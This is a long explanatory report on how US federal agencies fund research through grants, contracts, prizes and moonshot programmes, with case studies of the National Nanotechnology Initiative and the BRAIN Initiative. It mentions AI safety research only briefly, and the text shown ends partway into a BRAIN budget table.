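# Moonshot Science Programmes and Incentive Prizes of US Federal Agencies: Design, Results and Lessons for AI Safety Research

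## How US agencies pay for research, and where moonshots and prizes fit

A moonshot programme is a publicly funded research effort with one ambitious, named goal, usually with a timetable and several agencies or contractors. An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever reaches a stated goal or performs best at it. US federal agencies use both, though they pay for most research through ordinary grants and contracts. The name "moonshot" comes from the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Later moonshots include the National Nanotechnology Initiative and the BRAIN Initiative. Federal prizes have mostly been small. *Federal Prize Competitions* (2018), a Congressional Research Service report, found that agencies had held more than 840 competitions since 2010 and offered more than $280 million in total, a small fraction of what the government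 spends on research in a single year. In 2025 and 2026, both methods came into use in technical AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not.

### From the President's request to a signed grant

Each federal agency funds research that serves its own mission, and the government-wide figure is the sum of these budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the President requested about $181.4 billion. The Department of Defense accounted for 62% of that, the National Institutes of Health for 15%, the Department of Energy for 9%, NASA for 4% and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for 2%.

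Each year, every agency drafts a budget, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the President's budget office) revises it, and the President sends the combined request to Congress. The 2027 request was due in early February 2026 but came out on April 3, according to *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. Congress need not follow the request. For 2026, the President proposed cutting NSF's research funding by 55%, but Congress cut it by 3%. The 2027 request would again give NSF less than half of its current funding, $4.0 billion compared with about $8.8 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

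Congress sets up and funds programmes through two kinds of law. An authorisation permits a programme and may name a sum for it, while an appropriation provides the money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that Congress may give an authorised programme less than the authorised sum, or nothing, even where the authorisation reads "not less than" some amount. The agency generally cannot make up the shortfall with money provided for another purpose. Congress also sometimes appropriates money for a programme whose authorisation has lapsed, and the appropriation then serves as the legal permission. A scientist can therefore infer very little about how much money will arrive from news that Congress has "authorised" a large sum for research.

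When appropriations are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly continues the previous year's funding. A stopgap generally keeps agencies from starting new programmes unless Congress writes in an exception, as Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) stresses. Late appropriations alone can therefore delay a new initiative for months. As of early December 2026, the government is running on a stopgap that expires on December 11. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills for 2027 and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). OMB has since sent Congress the exceptions it would want in an extension to March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

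Federal law sets out when an agency should use a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement to pay for research. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency uses a contract when it is mainly buying something for the government's own use. It uses a grant when it is mainly supporting someone else's work for a public purpose and doesn't expect to be substantially involved. If it does expect substantial involvement, it uses a cooperative agreement, which is in effect a grant with federal staff taking part. Panels of outside scientists assess most applications for research grants. OMB proposed in 2026 to give political appointees authority over those awards, but the current stopgap puts the change on hold (Kovac, 2026, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*).

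### What OSTP can do without a research budget

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the President, is the nearest thing to a national planner for US research. The House Science Committee puts its budget at only $7.965 million, with 33 funded posts. That is roughly one dollar for every $23,000 in the 2026 research request. OSTP adds to its staff with people on loan from other agencies and universities, and with fellows often paid by outside organisations. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023) reports that OSTP's published staff list of October 2022 had 136 names, in a year when its budget request covered 46 posts.

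OSTP exerts its influence through the budget cycle, which Blevins divides into four steps. First, OSTP collects the agencies' views and, with OMB, writes a yearly memo on research priorities. The memo for fiscal year 2027 appeared in September 2025, according to Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025). Second, OSTP advises agencies as they prepare their budgets, although it does not review those budgets before they go to OMB. Third, during negotiations, it helps OMB check the proposals against the President's priorities. Finally, the President, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the decisions, with advice from OSTP.

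OSTP staff also chair or co-chair most of the committees and working groups of the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body through which agencies coordinate shared work. OSTP can therefore name a goal, bring half a dozen agencies together and press OMB to favour their budget requests. It has no research money to award, and it cannot replace funding that Congress has left out.

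### The parts of a moonshot and the parts of a prize

A moonshot is a way of organising research, and agencies still pay for that research through grants, contracts and sometimes prizes. Unlike an ordinary collection of research projects, a moonshot has a named goal that an outsider can understand and a plan that divides the goal into pieces of research, usually with dates. An office or committee coordinates the agencies so that they do not duplicate work or leave gaps. Congress or an agency also sets aside money for the goal, so that managers cannot go back to spending it on other work.

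Protected funding is the hardest part to get in the American system. Research money is spread over nine of the twelve annual spending bills, according to the 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's research funding survey. A ten-year plan that spans several agencies may therefore need several bills to provide enough money every year for ten years. Congress can authorise the whole decade at once, but that does not oblige a later Congress to fund any of it.

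A prize also has four main parts. The problem statement describes what a winning entry must do. The rules set who may enter, the deadline and the terms. The judging either ranks entries or marks each as a pass or fail, based on a physical test or a panel's opinion. The purse is the total money on offer, which may exceed what the sponsor ends up paying. Entrants need to know all of this before they start so they can decide whether to spend their own money. The 2010 law that lets every federal agency run prizes requires a public notice covering these points.

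Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel Prizes, reward past achievement, whereas inducement prizes set a target for people to meet. In 1919, Raymond Orteig offered an inducement prize of $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it eight years later. By 2007, inducement prizes made up 78% of the money in large prizes, those worth $100,000 or more, according to the research group Rethink Priorities.

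Economists distinguish push funding, such as grants, which pays for research effort, from pull funding, such as prizes, which pays for results. Purchase commitments, in which a buyer promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, are also pull funding.

### One problem, paid for three ways

Imagine an agency that wants a handheld device to measure lead in tap water, in under a minute, for less than $50 apiece. It has $3 million to spend. (The agency, the device and the figures are all invented.)

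If the agency chooses grants, it publishes a call for proposals. Forty groups apply, a panel ranks them, and three universities receive $1 million each over three years, drawing the money as they work. Each group chose its own method when it wrote its proposal, and the panel only chose which groups to fund. At the end, one group has a good paper on a new lead-binding dye, another has a device that works only in distilled water, and the third has little to show. The agency has spent its $3 million and can't reclaim any of it, because the groups had promised only to try their methods and they did so.

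If the agency chooses a contract, it writes a specification and hires one instrument company to build the device. This gives the agency far more say over the approach. Under a cost-plus contract, it covers the company's costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers pay for any overrun. Under a fixed-price contract, the company promises a device for $3 million and must absorb any overrun itself, so when nobody can tell whether the device can be built, companies quote a high price or do not bid. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Jason Crusan, who had used all these tools at NASA, said that fixed-price contracts worked best where NASA could specify the deliverables and the timeline. He said prizes worked best where NASA could state a problem clearly and a private market for the answer might exist.

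With a prize, the agency offers $3 million for the first device that reads 200 water samples to a stated accuracy. Thirty teams enter, using whatever methods they like. If no device passes before the deadline, the agency keeps the $3 million and pays only for running the contest. If one passes, the winner receives the $3 million and the other 29 teams get no payment for their work.

| | Grant | Contract | Prize |
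|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of failure | The agency | The agency if cost-plus, the company if fixed-price | The entrants |
| When the agency pays | In advance or as work proceeds | As costs arise or on delivery | After an entry wins |
| Who chooses the approach | The researchers, subject to the panel | Mostly the agency, through its specification and choice of bidder | Each entrant |

In Innovation Waypoints' *The Winding Path of DOE Prize Authority*, former Energy Department staff who built much of the department's prize programme report that winners typically receive their money within 10 to 30 days of sending in payment details and may spend it as they please. One winner told them that a $500,000 prize had been more useful than a $2 million grant. This is a single anecdote from people who now run a consultancy on funding design, but it is believable, because grant recipients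 must negotiate budgets and milestones, and negotiate again whenever the plan changes.

OMB and OSTP have promoted prizes on the ground that the government pays only for success. That is true of the prize money, but the competitors then bear the risk of failure, and they may be less able to bear it than the government. A laboratory with no savings cannot enter the lead contest, however good its idea. At the same workshop Philip Brookins, an economist who studies contests, asked whether the losers' wasted effort might discourage people from entering, and suggested reimbursing some of the losers. Many prizes now pay out in stages, which helps poorer teams and returns part of the risk to the agency. When Energy Department staff first proposed such a design, their superiors worried mainly that early winners would take the money and drop out.

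A prize also needs a goal clear enough that people can tell when it has been met, as with the lead detector. Grants are hard to replace for open-ended questions, such as how lead damages a developing brain. The Congressional Research Service cites expert advice that prizes should complement grants and contracts, not replace them.

### Why a success does not show that the money caused it

The effect of a prize is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The second outcome, called the counterfactual, can't be observed. If a team wins the lead contest, the $3 million may not be the reason its lead detector exists. The team may have been two years into the work when the agency announced the prize, and planning to sell the device anyway. The prize may also have drawn good engineers away from something more useful.

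The same problem applies to a moonshot's by-products more than to its main goal. Apollo landed people on the Moon in 1969, and it seems unlikely that anyone would have done so then without government funding. It is harder to tell whether the programme caused the advances in electronics and materials that accompanied it, because other buyers wanted them too and might have had them without it a few years later, or even sooner.

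A story that prize advocates like to tell has the same gap. In 2000 the mining company Goldcorp published its confidential geological data and offered $575,000 to whoever could best say where to dig. Innovation Waypoints reports that entrants identified 110 sites and that the company went on to find more than $6 billion in gold. But it also reports that Goldcorp already knew about half of those sites and that its geologists were sure more gold was there, so they would presumably have kept looking. It estimates that the prize saved two to three years of exploration, which is a much better guess at the prize's effect than the $6 billion.

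The historian Zorina Khan similarly warns in *Inventing Prizes* that the standard anecdotes about prizes may be misleading, including that of the eighteenth-century Longitude Prize for finding a ship's position at sea. Rethink Priorities found little quantitative evidence on whether prizes increase innovation. It attributed this partly to the difficulty of estimating what would have happened without a prize and to a heavy reliance on historical case studies.

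Better evidence needs a comparison. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses the term "impact evaluation" in *Program Evaluation* (2021) for a study that estimates what would have happened without the programme. The cleanest method is a lottery, in which an agency could list twenty suitable problems, offer prizes for ten at random, and compare progress on the two sets. Agencies seldom want to leave such choices to chance, but a researcher can instead compare applicants who only just won funding with those who only just missed it, since the two groups should be nearly alike in quality. Comparing a field that has a prize with similar fields that have none is easier but gives weaker evidence, because sponsors tend to pick fields that are already moving fast.

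An administrative rule can sometimes substitute for random assignment in measuring a prize's effect. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* examines the contests of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which for part of their history assigned prizes to categories of farm machinery by strict rotation. If judges had chosen ploughs because ploughs were already improving quickly, plough patents would have risen after the prize even if it had no effect. Under the rotation, ploughs were chosen regardless of how quickly they were improving, so a jump in good inventions at that point is much more likely to come from the prize. The study found large effects on the number of entries and the quality of inventions, and both held during the rotation years.

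Any such comparison also needs something to measure. GAO separates outputs, the direct products of a programme, from outcomes, the results of those products. For the lead detector, the outputs are the papers and the thirty contest entries. The outcome is a device that works in real kitchens, which none of those entries guarantees. Wider economic effects, such as new firms, cheaper water testing and fewer children with lead in their blood, come later still. Agencies mostly report outputs because they can count them within the year. The counterfactual problem also grows at each later stage. The prize plainly caused the thirty entries, but it is harder to say whether it caused the device. It is harder still to say whether it caused a fall in lead poisoning ten years later, by which time the city has also replaced its pipes.

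## Coordinating many agencies around one field: the National Nanotechnology Initiative

Since fiscal year 2001, the National Nanotechnology Initiative has coordinated federal research on understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick). Materials can behave differently at that scale. Silver particles, for example, look gold at 100 nanometres, green at 80 and blue at 40. Agencies count nearly $47 billion of spending under the initiative, including the request for 2026, but it has never had its own fund. Its record therefore shows how much a government can gain by coordinating research that its agencies fund separately.

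### From a working group to an act of Congress

Between 1985 and 1990, NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) each spent about $50 million a year on 100 or fewer nanoscale research projects. By the end of the 1990s, spending had risen to between $100 million and $200 million, and the number of projects to between 400 and 500. These figures, in 2021 dollars, come from *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts.

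In the late 1990s, an interagency working group under the National Science and Technology Council set out to turn this scattered work into a national programme. It made its case to the public in *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, published in September 1999. The argument to the White House was as much about competition as about science. Japan and Germany were already investing strategically, and supporters argued that the United States could keep pace only if its agencies worked together. President Clinton announced the initiative in a speech at Caltech in January 2000, and Congress provided $422 million for the first year.

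The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law under President George W. Bush in December 2003, gave the initiative a legal basis that could outlast a change of president. It set up a coordinating subcommittee, a coordination office and an advisory panel, and it required regular outside reviews. It also authorised funding for individual agencies, but only up to fiscal year 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Bills to renew the act failed in several later Congresses. The lapse seems to have done little harm, since many of the act's other provisions have no end date and agencies have reported more than $1.5 billion a year in funding since 2008.

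Unlike Apollo, the initiative has no defined endpoint. Its four founding goals were world-class research, the transfer of technology into products, a skilled workforce with good facilities, and responsible development. None of them has a completion date or a test for when it has been met. In 2011 Mihail Roco of NSF, one of the initiative's early leaders, forecast that researchers would discover new phenomena until 2010 and build them into products until 2020, after which the field would merge with other technologies. No agency had to meet this forecast. The BRAIN Initiative later started from a much more detailed scientific plan.

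### Running an initiative without a central fund

The initiative's budget, which officials call a crosscut, is the sum of its agencies' nanotechnology spending. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) explains that each agency settles its own spending with OMB, OSTP and Congress, and that the figures are then combined under five shared categories. Twenty departments, independent agencies and commissions take part, and ten of them have funding in the 2026 request.

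Suppose NIH gives a chemist a grant to build a nanoparticle that carries a cancer drug. An NIH panel picks the project in the usual way, and NIH pays for it from its regular appropriation. NIH then counts the grant in its nanotechnology total, under applications. Nothing changes for the chemist, who may never learn that the grant is part of a national initiative.

Officials from the agencies meet in the Nanoscale Science, Engineering, and Technology Subcommittee, which OSTP and the Department of Energy currently co-chair. The subcommittee writes a strategic plan, but it can't tell any agency what to fund. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office does the staff work, which it described in 2009 as including budget reports, workshops, and public outreach.

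This coordination cost about $3 million a year, according to the National Academies' *A Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2020), or roughly $1 for every $600 that agencies then reported as nanotechnology spending. The agencies split the cost roughly in proportion to the spending they report.

Officials from 12 agencies whom PCAST interviewed in 2023 most often praised the initiative for putting them in touch with agencies they would not otherwise deal with. They also said that subcommittees without a comparable staff were less effective. Congress used a similar structure for the later National Quantum Initiative.

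But the National Academies committee of 2020 described the approach as "weak" coordination. It struggled to find evidence that anyone regularly checked the research against the government's stated priorities. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* found that when every agency shares responsibility for something, such as replacing old laboratory equipment, sometimes none of them pays because each has other priorities.

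That matters because shared laboratories are the initiative's most tangible product. Machines that draw patterns a few nanometres wide are often too expensive for a single research group, so agencies put them in centres where outsiders can book time. NSF supports 16 main sites, the Department of Energy has five centres, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Cancer Institute have one each. In 2018 more than 13,000 people used the NSF network. Nearly 3,400 came from outside the host institutions, representing more than 200 academic institutions and more than 900 companies.

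### The budget and the office in 2026

Reported spending rose from about half a billion dollars in 2001 to about $1.8 billion in 2010, and it was $2.25 billion in 2024. The National Science and Technology Council gives the recent figures by category, in millions of dollars:

| Category | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | 1,059.6 | 984.7 | 716.5 |
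| Applications, devices and systems | 857.3 | 813.5 | 496.3 |
| Research facilities and instruments | 250.9 | 250.4 | 211.8 |
| Education and workforce | 26.6 | 24.8 | 9.1 |
| Responsible development | 53.9 | 49.1 | 15.5 |
| Total | 2,248.3 | 2,122.4 | 1,449.1 |

The 2026 request is 32% below the 2025 estimate. NSF's part would fall by two-thirds and NIH's by 40%, while the Department of Defense's would rise by 9%. The total could fall without any decision against nanotechnology, because the administration wanted a much smaller NSF and the initiative has no money of its own to make up the difference. Since Congress rejected most of the NSF cut, actual spending in 2026 is probably well above the request.

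The coordination office still exists. It supplies the subcommittee's executive secretary, lends staff to the group that coordinates federal semiconductor research, and runs the initiative's website. Its future is less certain, because the outside reviewers disagree about whether the initiative still needs the 2003 act.

### What the outside reviewers concluded

The act set up two series of reviews, one by the National Academies and one by an advisory panel, a role PCAST has filled since 2004. PCAST estimates that a review can cost $1.5 million to $2 million. At that price, the fourteen reviews so far would have cost at least $21 million, enough to pay for seven years of coordination.

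The 2020 National Academies committee assessed the initiative against each of its goals. It found that the initiative had performed exceptionally well on research for its first 10 to 12 years, but that other countries were now challenging the American lead. The initiative had done less to move technology into products. It had built excellent laboratories but had no national strategy for training a workforce. The committee praised its work on responsible development but noted that agencies seemed to be losing interest. It recommended keeping the initiative but redesigning and renaming it, with more effort on getting discoveries to market.

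These verdicts rest mostly on expert judgement. The committee met five times in 2019 and heard from invited speakers. Its preface thanks 28 people by name for their contributions, half of whom worked for federal agencies that take part in the initiative. The committee asked the coordination office for data on the outcomes of its commercial efforts but could not get any. It was startled to find that StatNano, a website based in Iran, was in many cases more comprehensive than the initiative's own sites. An earlier review had asked for better data seven years before.

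In 2023, by contrast, PCAST argued that nanotechnology had matured and advised the President to work with Congress to end the act or substantially revise it. The subcommittee would continue, but the compulsory reviews and the annual budget report could end. PCAST noted that funding had levelled off and that agencies had once asked for nanotechnology itself but now tended to ask for solutions to a problem, with nanotechnology as one possible approach.

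The 2025 National Academies committee replied that this was not the time to end the act. It wanted Congress to reauthorise the programme within two years as the National Nanotechnology *Infrastructure*, with money to renew the laboratories. Maintaining a machine costs 10% to 20% of its purchase price every year, and the committee found that some universities were paying for maintenance with donations and money meant for newly hired professors. There was no public map of all the laboratories that outsiders can use, so the committee also asked the coordination office for one. As of April 2026, the agencies were still considering the recommendations.

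The disagreement is partly about what coordination is for. PCAST saw it as help that a young field would outgrow, while the 2025 committee saw it as a way to maintain shared equipment, which more people need as nanotechnology spreads into medicine, energy and computing. Both could be right, in which case Congress could drop much of the planning and reporting and fund the laboratories directly.

NSF, one of the initiative's largest funders, paid for both National Academies reviews, and many committee members worked in the field. The 2020 committee still criticised the coordination office quite sharply, but scientists who depend on shared laboratories are unlikely to recommend closing them.

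### Would the field have grown anyway?

The White House's *PCAST Releases Report Outlining Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023) calls the initiative "a driving force" behind microelectronics, mRNA vaccines and new energy technologies.

The reviews come closest to testing that claim when they compare countries. The United States once led in nanotechnology patents and was close behind the European Union in papers. China overtook the United States in patents in 2010 and passed both it and the European Union in papers in 2013, and the gaps have widened since. The 2025 National Academies committee took this as evidence that the United States was losing its leadership, and linked it to stagnant spending on laboratories.

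The comparison can't show whether the initiative worked. Without it, America might have fallen behind sooner or done equally well. China's output of papers has grown much faster than America's across all of science and engineering, so the nanotechnology figures may have little to do with nanotechnology policy. There is also no control group, because more than 49 countries had followed the United States with their own national initiatives by 2011.

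Comparing the years before and after 2001 is also problematic because NSF and NIH were already expanding nanotechnology research quickly in the 1990s. PCAST used a keyword search to count nanotechnology papers with at least one American author, and found about 6,000 in 2005 and more than 180,000 in 2018. Reported federal spending had grown only about fourfold since 2001, so much of the increase in papers must have come from other funding, cheaper or faster research, or scientists describing their work with a newly popular word.

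Even the individual successes are hard to attribute to the initiative. PCAST's list of achievements in nanotechnology includes six Nobel Prizes, one of them awarded in 1996, before the initiative existed. A better example from the list is the 2018 discovery that two one-atom-thick sheets of carbon, stacked at a slight angle, can conduct electricity without resistance, for which PCAST credits funding from three NSF-supported centres. But two of those centres belonged to NSF programmes that cover far more than nanotechnology, and NSF might well have paid for them without a national initiative.

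NSF could run a better study by comparing universities that narrowly won one of its shared laboratories with those that narrowly lost, and tracking the patents, papers and new companies in each group. This would measure the effect of a laboratory, which is easier to isolate than the effect of the whole initiative.

### Did agencies relabel existing work?

A rise in a budget added up across agencies may not reflect any new research. If a President favours nanotechnology, an agency can appear to support it by counting research it was already doing.

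Some of the first year's money must have been relabelled, given how much NSF and NIH were already spending on nanotechnology in the late 1990s. The 2020 National Academies committee found that researchers did not necessarily know whether they were "part of the NNI", because their grants often carried no such label. Few calls for proposals mentioned nanotechnology explicitly. This is consistent with relabelling, but it could also be true of new grants that agencies had not advertised as nanotechnology.

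The published figures show more clearly that counting rules affect the totals. NASA reported $11.6 million of nanotechnology spending in 2022 and $80.1 million in 2024. According to a note in the National Science and Technology Council report, the newer figure includes work by NASA's science directorate that the agency had not reported before. The COVID-19 vaccines had a larger effect. They deliver their genetic material inside fatty nanoparticles, so a federal biomedical agency's emergency spending could count as nanotechnology. That spending came to $2.9 billion in 2020 alone, more than everything else in the initiative that year. The council leaves it out of its chart of long-term trends, which seems sensible, but including it would change the trend substantially.

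Defenders of the initiative can fairly reply that its laboratories are real, since an agency can't produce a new clean room by relabelling an old grant. They can also reply that a list of existing work is useful, because officials can't spot duplication until they know what each agency is doing. That justifies the crosscut as an inventory, but not the treatment of $47 billion as money that the initiative added to American science.

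Agencies also have a slight incentive to report less spending, because the amount they pay for the coordination office depends on the spending they report. At the 2020 rate, an agency that counted an extra $100 million would owe less than $200,000 more, probably too little to discourage anyone. However, the 2020 committee worried that agencies might try to minimise these charges once they had a quantum office to support as well.

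### Did the research reach the market?

The 2020 committee concluded that the initiative's commercial return had not reached its potential. It called the initiative's role in moving discoveries out of the laboratory "rather small" and thought Europe, Japan and China were doing better. Those regions had built centres where companies, researchers and investors work side by side, and sometimes small factories where firms can try out production.

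The committee offered only weak quantitative evidence for this. It cited market forecasts that the US share of sales of nanotechnology-enabled products would fall from about 25% to 23%, and a report that companies license only about 5% of inventions at Columbia University, a figure that covers inventions of every kind. Its best foreign example was a Dutch partnership with a four-to-one return on its investment, according to the partnership's own final report.

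PCAST gave a more favourable picture, reporting that in 2017 more than 3,700 American companies that identified themselves as nanotechnology businesses employed over 171,000 people and had $42 billion in revenue. These figures understate the size of the industry because they leave out larger firms that use nanotechnology in only some of their products. But they probably far overstate what the initiative achieved, because they include every sale by companies that might have existed anyway. Revenue also isn't profit, so the $42 billion is not a return on the research budget.

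There is some evidence that the work has moved closer to practical use. The share of the budget spent on applications and devices rose from under 24% in 2016 to over 38% in 2024. Agencies have also given small businesses more than $2.7 billion for nanotechnology since 2004. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now spends $11 million to $12 million a year on nanotechnology, up from just under $8 million, because it has more medical products that use the technology to review. But PCAST, which was generally enthusiastic, called the development of nanomedicines underwhelming compared with the hopes of the late 1990s.

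The 2020 committee suggested that other countries might look better at this stage partly because they started later. American research had already supplied much of the basic science, so they could put their money into products. If so, the initiative could have greatly benefited the world despite a weak commercial record at home, though its supporters had not argued for it on those grounds.

### Studying the risks of a technology while promoting it

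Some properties that make nanomaterials useful, such as greater chemical reactivity, could also make them harmful to breathe or to release into rivers. The initiative has therefore funded research on health and environmental risks from the beginning. It counts this work under "responsible development", which also covers ethical, legal and social questions. That category received $53.9 million in 2024, or 2.4% of the total, so research on health and environmental risks received somewhat less.

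Several agencies share the work, and a working group of the subcommittee coordinates them. In 2024 NIH accounted for $19.1 million of the category, NSF for $13.5 million, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) for $10.5 million and the Environmental Protection Agency for $4.3 million. Some of the results have been useful beyond the original problem. For example, NIOSH researchers have adapted their methods for identifying carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon, to look for plastic particles in human tissue.

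The objection to this arrangement is that the same office promotes the technology and helps oversee the study of its dangers. According to PolicyRisk's *§7502 Program Coordination*, a summary of the law, the office's duties include helping federal agencies and American industry adopt new nanotechnology early. The office also supports the subcommittee whose working group coordinates risk research. Officials whose job is to encourage an industry have a reason to prefer reassuring studies or to postpone awkward questions.

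In the office's defence, it neither funds nor conducts the studies. NIOSH exists to protect workers and the Environmental Protection Agency to protect the environment, and both choose their own projects. The 2020 National Academies committee thought that the initiative had done exceptionally well in this area and that other countries recognised its leadership. Keeping risk research inside the programme also gives toxicologists early contact with the people who make the materials.

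However, the official case for the research lends the objection some support. The National Science and Technology Council says such work builds public confidence and regulatory certainty, and so "speeds laboratory discoveries to market". That is a reasonable benefit to hope for, but a study that found a serious hazard would be at least as valuable, even though it would slow a product down.

The budget poses a more immediate problem than the conflict of interest. The 2026 request would cut responsible development by 68%, to about 1% of the total, and would leave NIOSH with nothing for nanotechnology. The initiative has no central fund, so it cannot protect a minimum share for safety when the agencies that do the work lose money. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a non-voting member of the subcommittee, said in 2017 that it expected the number of consumer products containing nanomaterials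 to rise considerably by 2027. It spent about $50,000 on nanotechnology in 2024 and estimated that it would spend nothing in 2025.

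## Writing a scientific plan and paying for it: the BRAIN Initiative

In 2013 President Obama announced the Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative, which aims to work out how the brain functions and eventually to treat its disorders. Several agencies joined, and NIH started its programme in fiscal year 2014. Congress gives NIH money specifically for BRAIN, whereas the nanotechnology budget is a total of what agencies spend on the subject. NIH had a detailed scientific plan for the BRAIN money within about a year. The plan has been more stable than the funding, which reached $680 million in 2023 and fell to $321 million in 2025.

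### Seven priorities, none of them a disease

A presidential announcement doesn't tell a programme manager which applications to fund. NIH's director therefore turned to an advisory committee, whose report, *BRAIN 2025: A Scientific Vision*, came out in 2014. Bader, Bingham and colleagues (2025), in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, list its seven priorities, which in plainer words were:

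1. Discovering diversity: find out what kinds of cell the brain contains.
2. Maps at multiple scales: trace how those cells connect, from single contacts up to the whole brain.
3. The brain in action: record from many cells at once while the brain is doing something.
4. Demonstrating causality: change the activity of chosen cells and see what happens to behaviour.
5. Identifying fundamental principles: develop theories, and methods for analysing the data.
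6. Advancing human neuroscience: study the human brain directly, for instance in patients who have electrodes implanted.
7. From the BRAIN Initiative to the brain: combine the other six.

The committee put tools and basic knowledge ahead of treatments, although the hope of treatments was a large part of the initiative's public appeal. The case for this order is that neuroscientists in 2013 could not yet do the experiments that better treatments would depend on. Miller, Chen and colleagues recall in *The BRAIN Initiative* (2024) that neuroscientists lacked a detailed account of the brain's cell types and circuits. They also lacked methods for studying them in living animals. BRAIN offered grants specifically to build those methods, which brought engineers, chemists and mathematicians into a field that biologists had dominated.

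There is also a practical argument for funding general tools. A better way of recording from neurons helps anyone who studies any brain disorder, so it is useful more widely than a drug for Parkinson's disease. NIH's institutes already paid for research on particular diseases, so money for tools was less likely to duplicate their work. Progress is also easier to measure, because it's fairly easy to check whether a new probe records from more cells than the old one, whereas nobody in 2014 could have said with the same confidence what would count as a quarter of the way to a cure for schizophrenia.

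The drawback is that patients wait longer for treatments, and when one arrives, it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed. Miller and colleagues credit BRAIN's work on cell types with helping to advance brain implants that let people speak or control prosthetics, and more personalised electrical stimulation for severe depression. But researchers were already testing both kinds of device in people before 2013. The nine authors are also neuroscientists publicly arguing for a bigger BRAIN budget, so the benefits they list are best treated as possible rather than established.

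In 2013, some neuroscientists complained that the initiative had no clear goal, and that recording from ever more neurons would produce data that nobody had a theory to explain. Others feared that a large project would take money from small laboratories pursuing their own ideas.

The plan partly answered the complaint about theory by making theory a priority in its own right. It also told NIH to balance small laboratories against big teams. In the circuit research that Bader and colleagues examined, $384 million went to projects the size of a single laboratory or a little larger, and $403 million went to large teams. NIH's other spending on similar neuroscience grew fairly steadily, by an average of 4.2% a year, across the decade before BRAIN and the decade after. It might have grown faster without BRAIN, but there is no obvious sign that BRAIN took money from it.

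### From a priority to a shared tool

The cell atlas, probably the plan's best-known product, came from the priority on cell diversity. NIH set up a consortium of laboratories, the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network. Its members checked that the newest methods of single-cell genomics, which measure gene activity one cell at a time, worked on brain tissue, and then scaled them up. Cells with similar patterns of gene activity count as one type. Further measurements show where in the brain each type sits and which chemical marks on its DNA help control its genes.

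By 2023 the network had produced an atlas of the whole mouse brain, the first for any mammal, along with draft censuses for humans and other primates. A laboratory studying one type of cell can look up the genes that distinguish it, then try to build a molecular switch that works only in that type. NIH has since started larger projects that build on the census. One extends the atlas, another maps the wiring between cells, and a third, called the Armamentarium, develops ways of delivering genes to chosen types of cell.

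A shared tool also needs upkeep. BRAIN's large data projects now hold nearly 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) in nine repositories that don't connect with one another, according to *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. A researcher who wants to compare the genes, wiring and activity of the same cells has to move between several platforms.

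In a smaller programme, NIH staff acted on the priority about fundamental principles by writing a funding call for theories, models and mathematical methods. It offered three-year grants with unusually strict rules on how the money could be used. Applicants had to have the likely users of a tool evaluate it. They could run experiments only to set the values in a model or to test whether the tool worked, so nobody could use the grant for an ordinary laboratory study that included some software. After the first round, NIH added a condition that the work must yield knowledge about individual cells over periods of less than a second.

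A panel of scientists then scored the applications. In BRAIN as a whole, a good score does not guarantee a grant, because NIH staff choose among the well-scored applications by how well they fit the programme's priorities. The written plan has most of its practical effect at this second step.

NIH committed $65 million to these computational grants over ten years. Some of the most popular results are software for calcium imaging, a technique in which neurons light up under a microscope when they are active. The technique produces a video of flickering, overlapping blobs, and the software helps to work out which cell was active and when. Several of the most popular packages come from the group of Liam Paninski, who held two of these grants and a larger team award. It is hard to tell which grant paid for which tool even in this case, where a single group produced software that people can download.

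### Two streams of money

By late 2024, NIH had made 1,575 BRAIN awards to 1,705 lead researchers at 265 institutions. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* describes two funding streams. Congress sets the first, the base allocation, every year as a line in the budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres. The second comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed a sum for BRAIN in advance for each year from 2017 to 2026. The Senate's 2026 bill, for example, split the Cures money equally between the neurological institute and the mental health institute, at $97.5 million each, according to FABBS's *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025).

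The 2026 figure comes from *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), a letter from the Society for Neuroscience to its members. The earlier figures come from NIH. All are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
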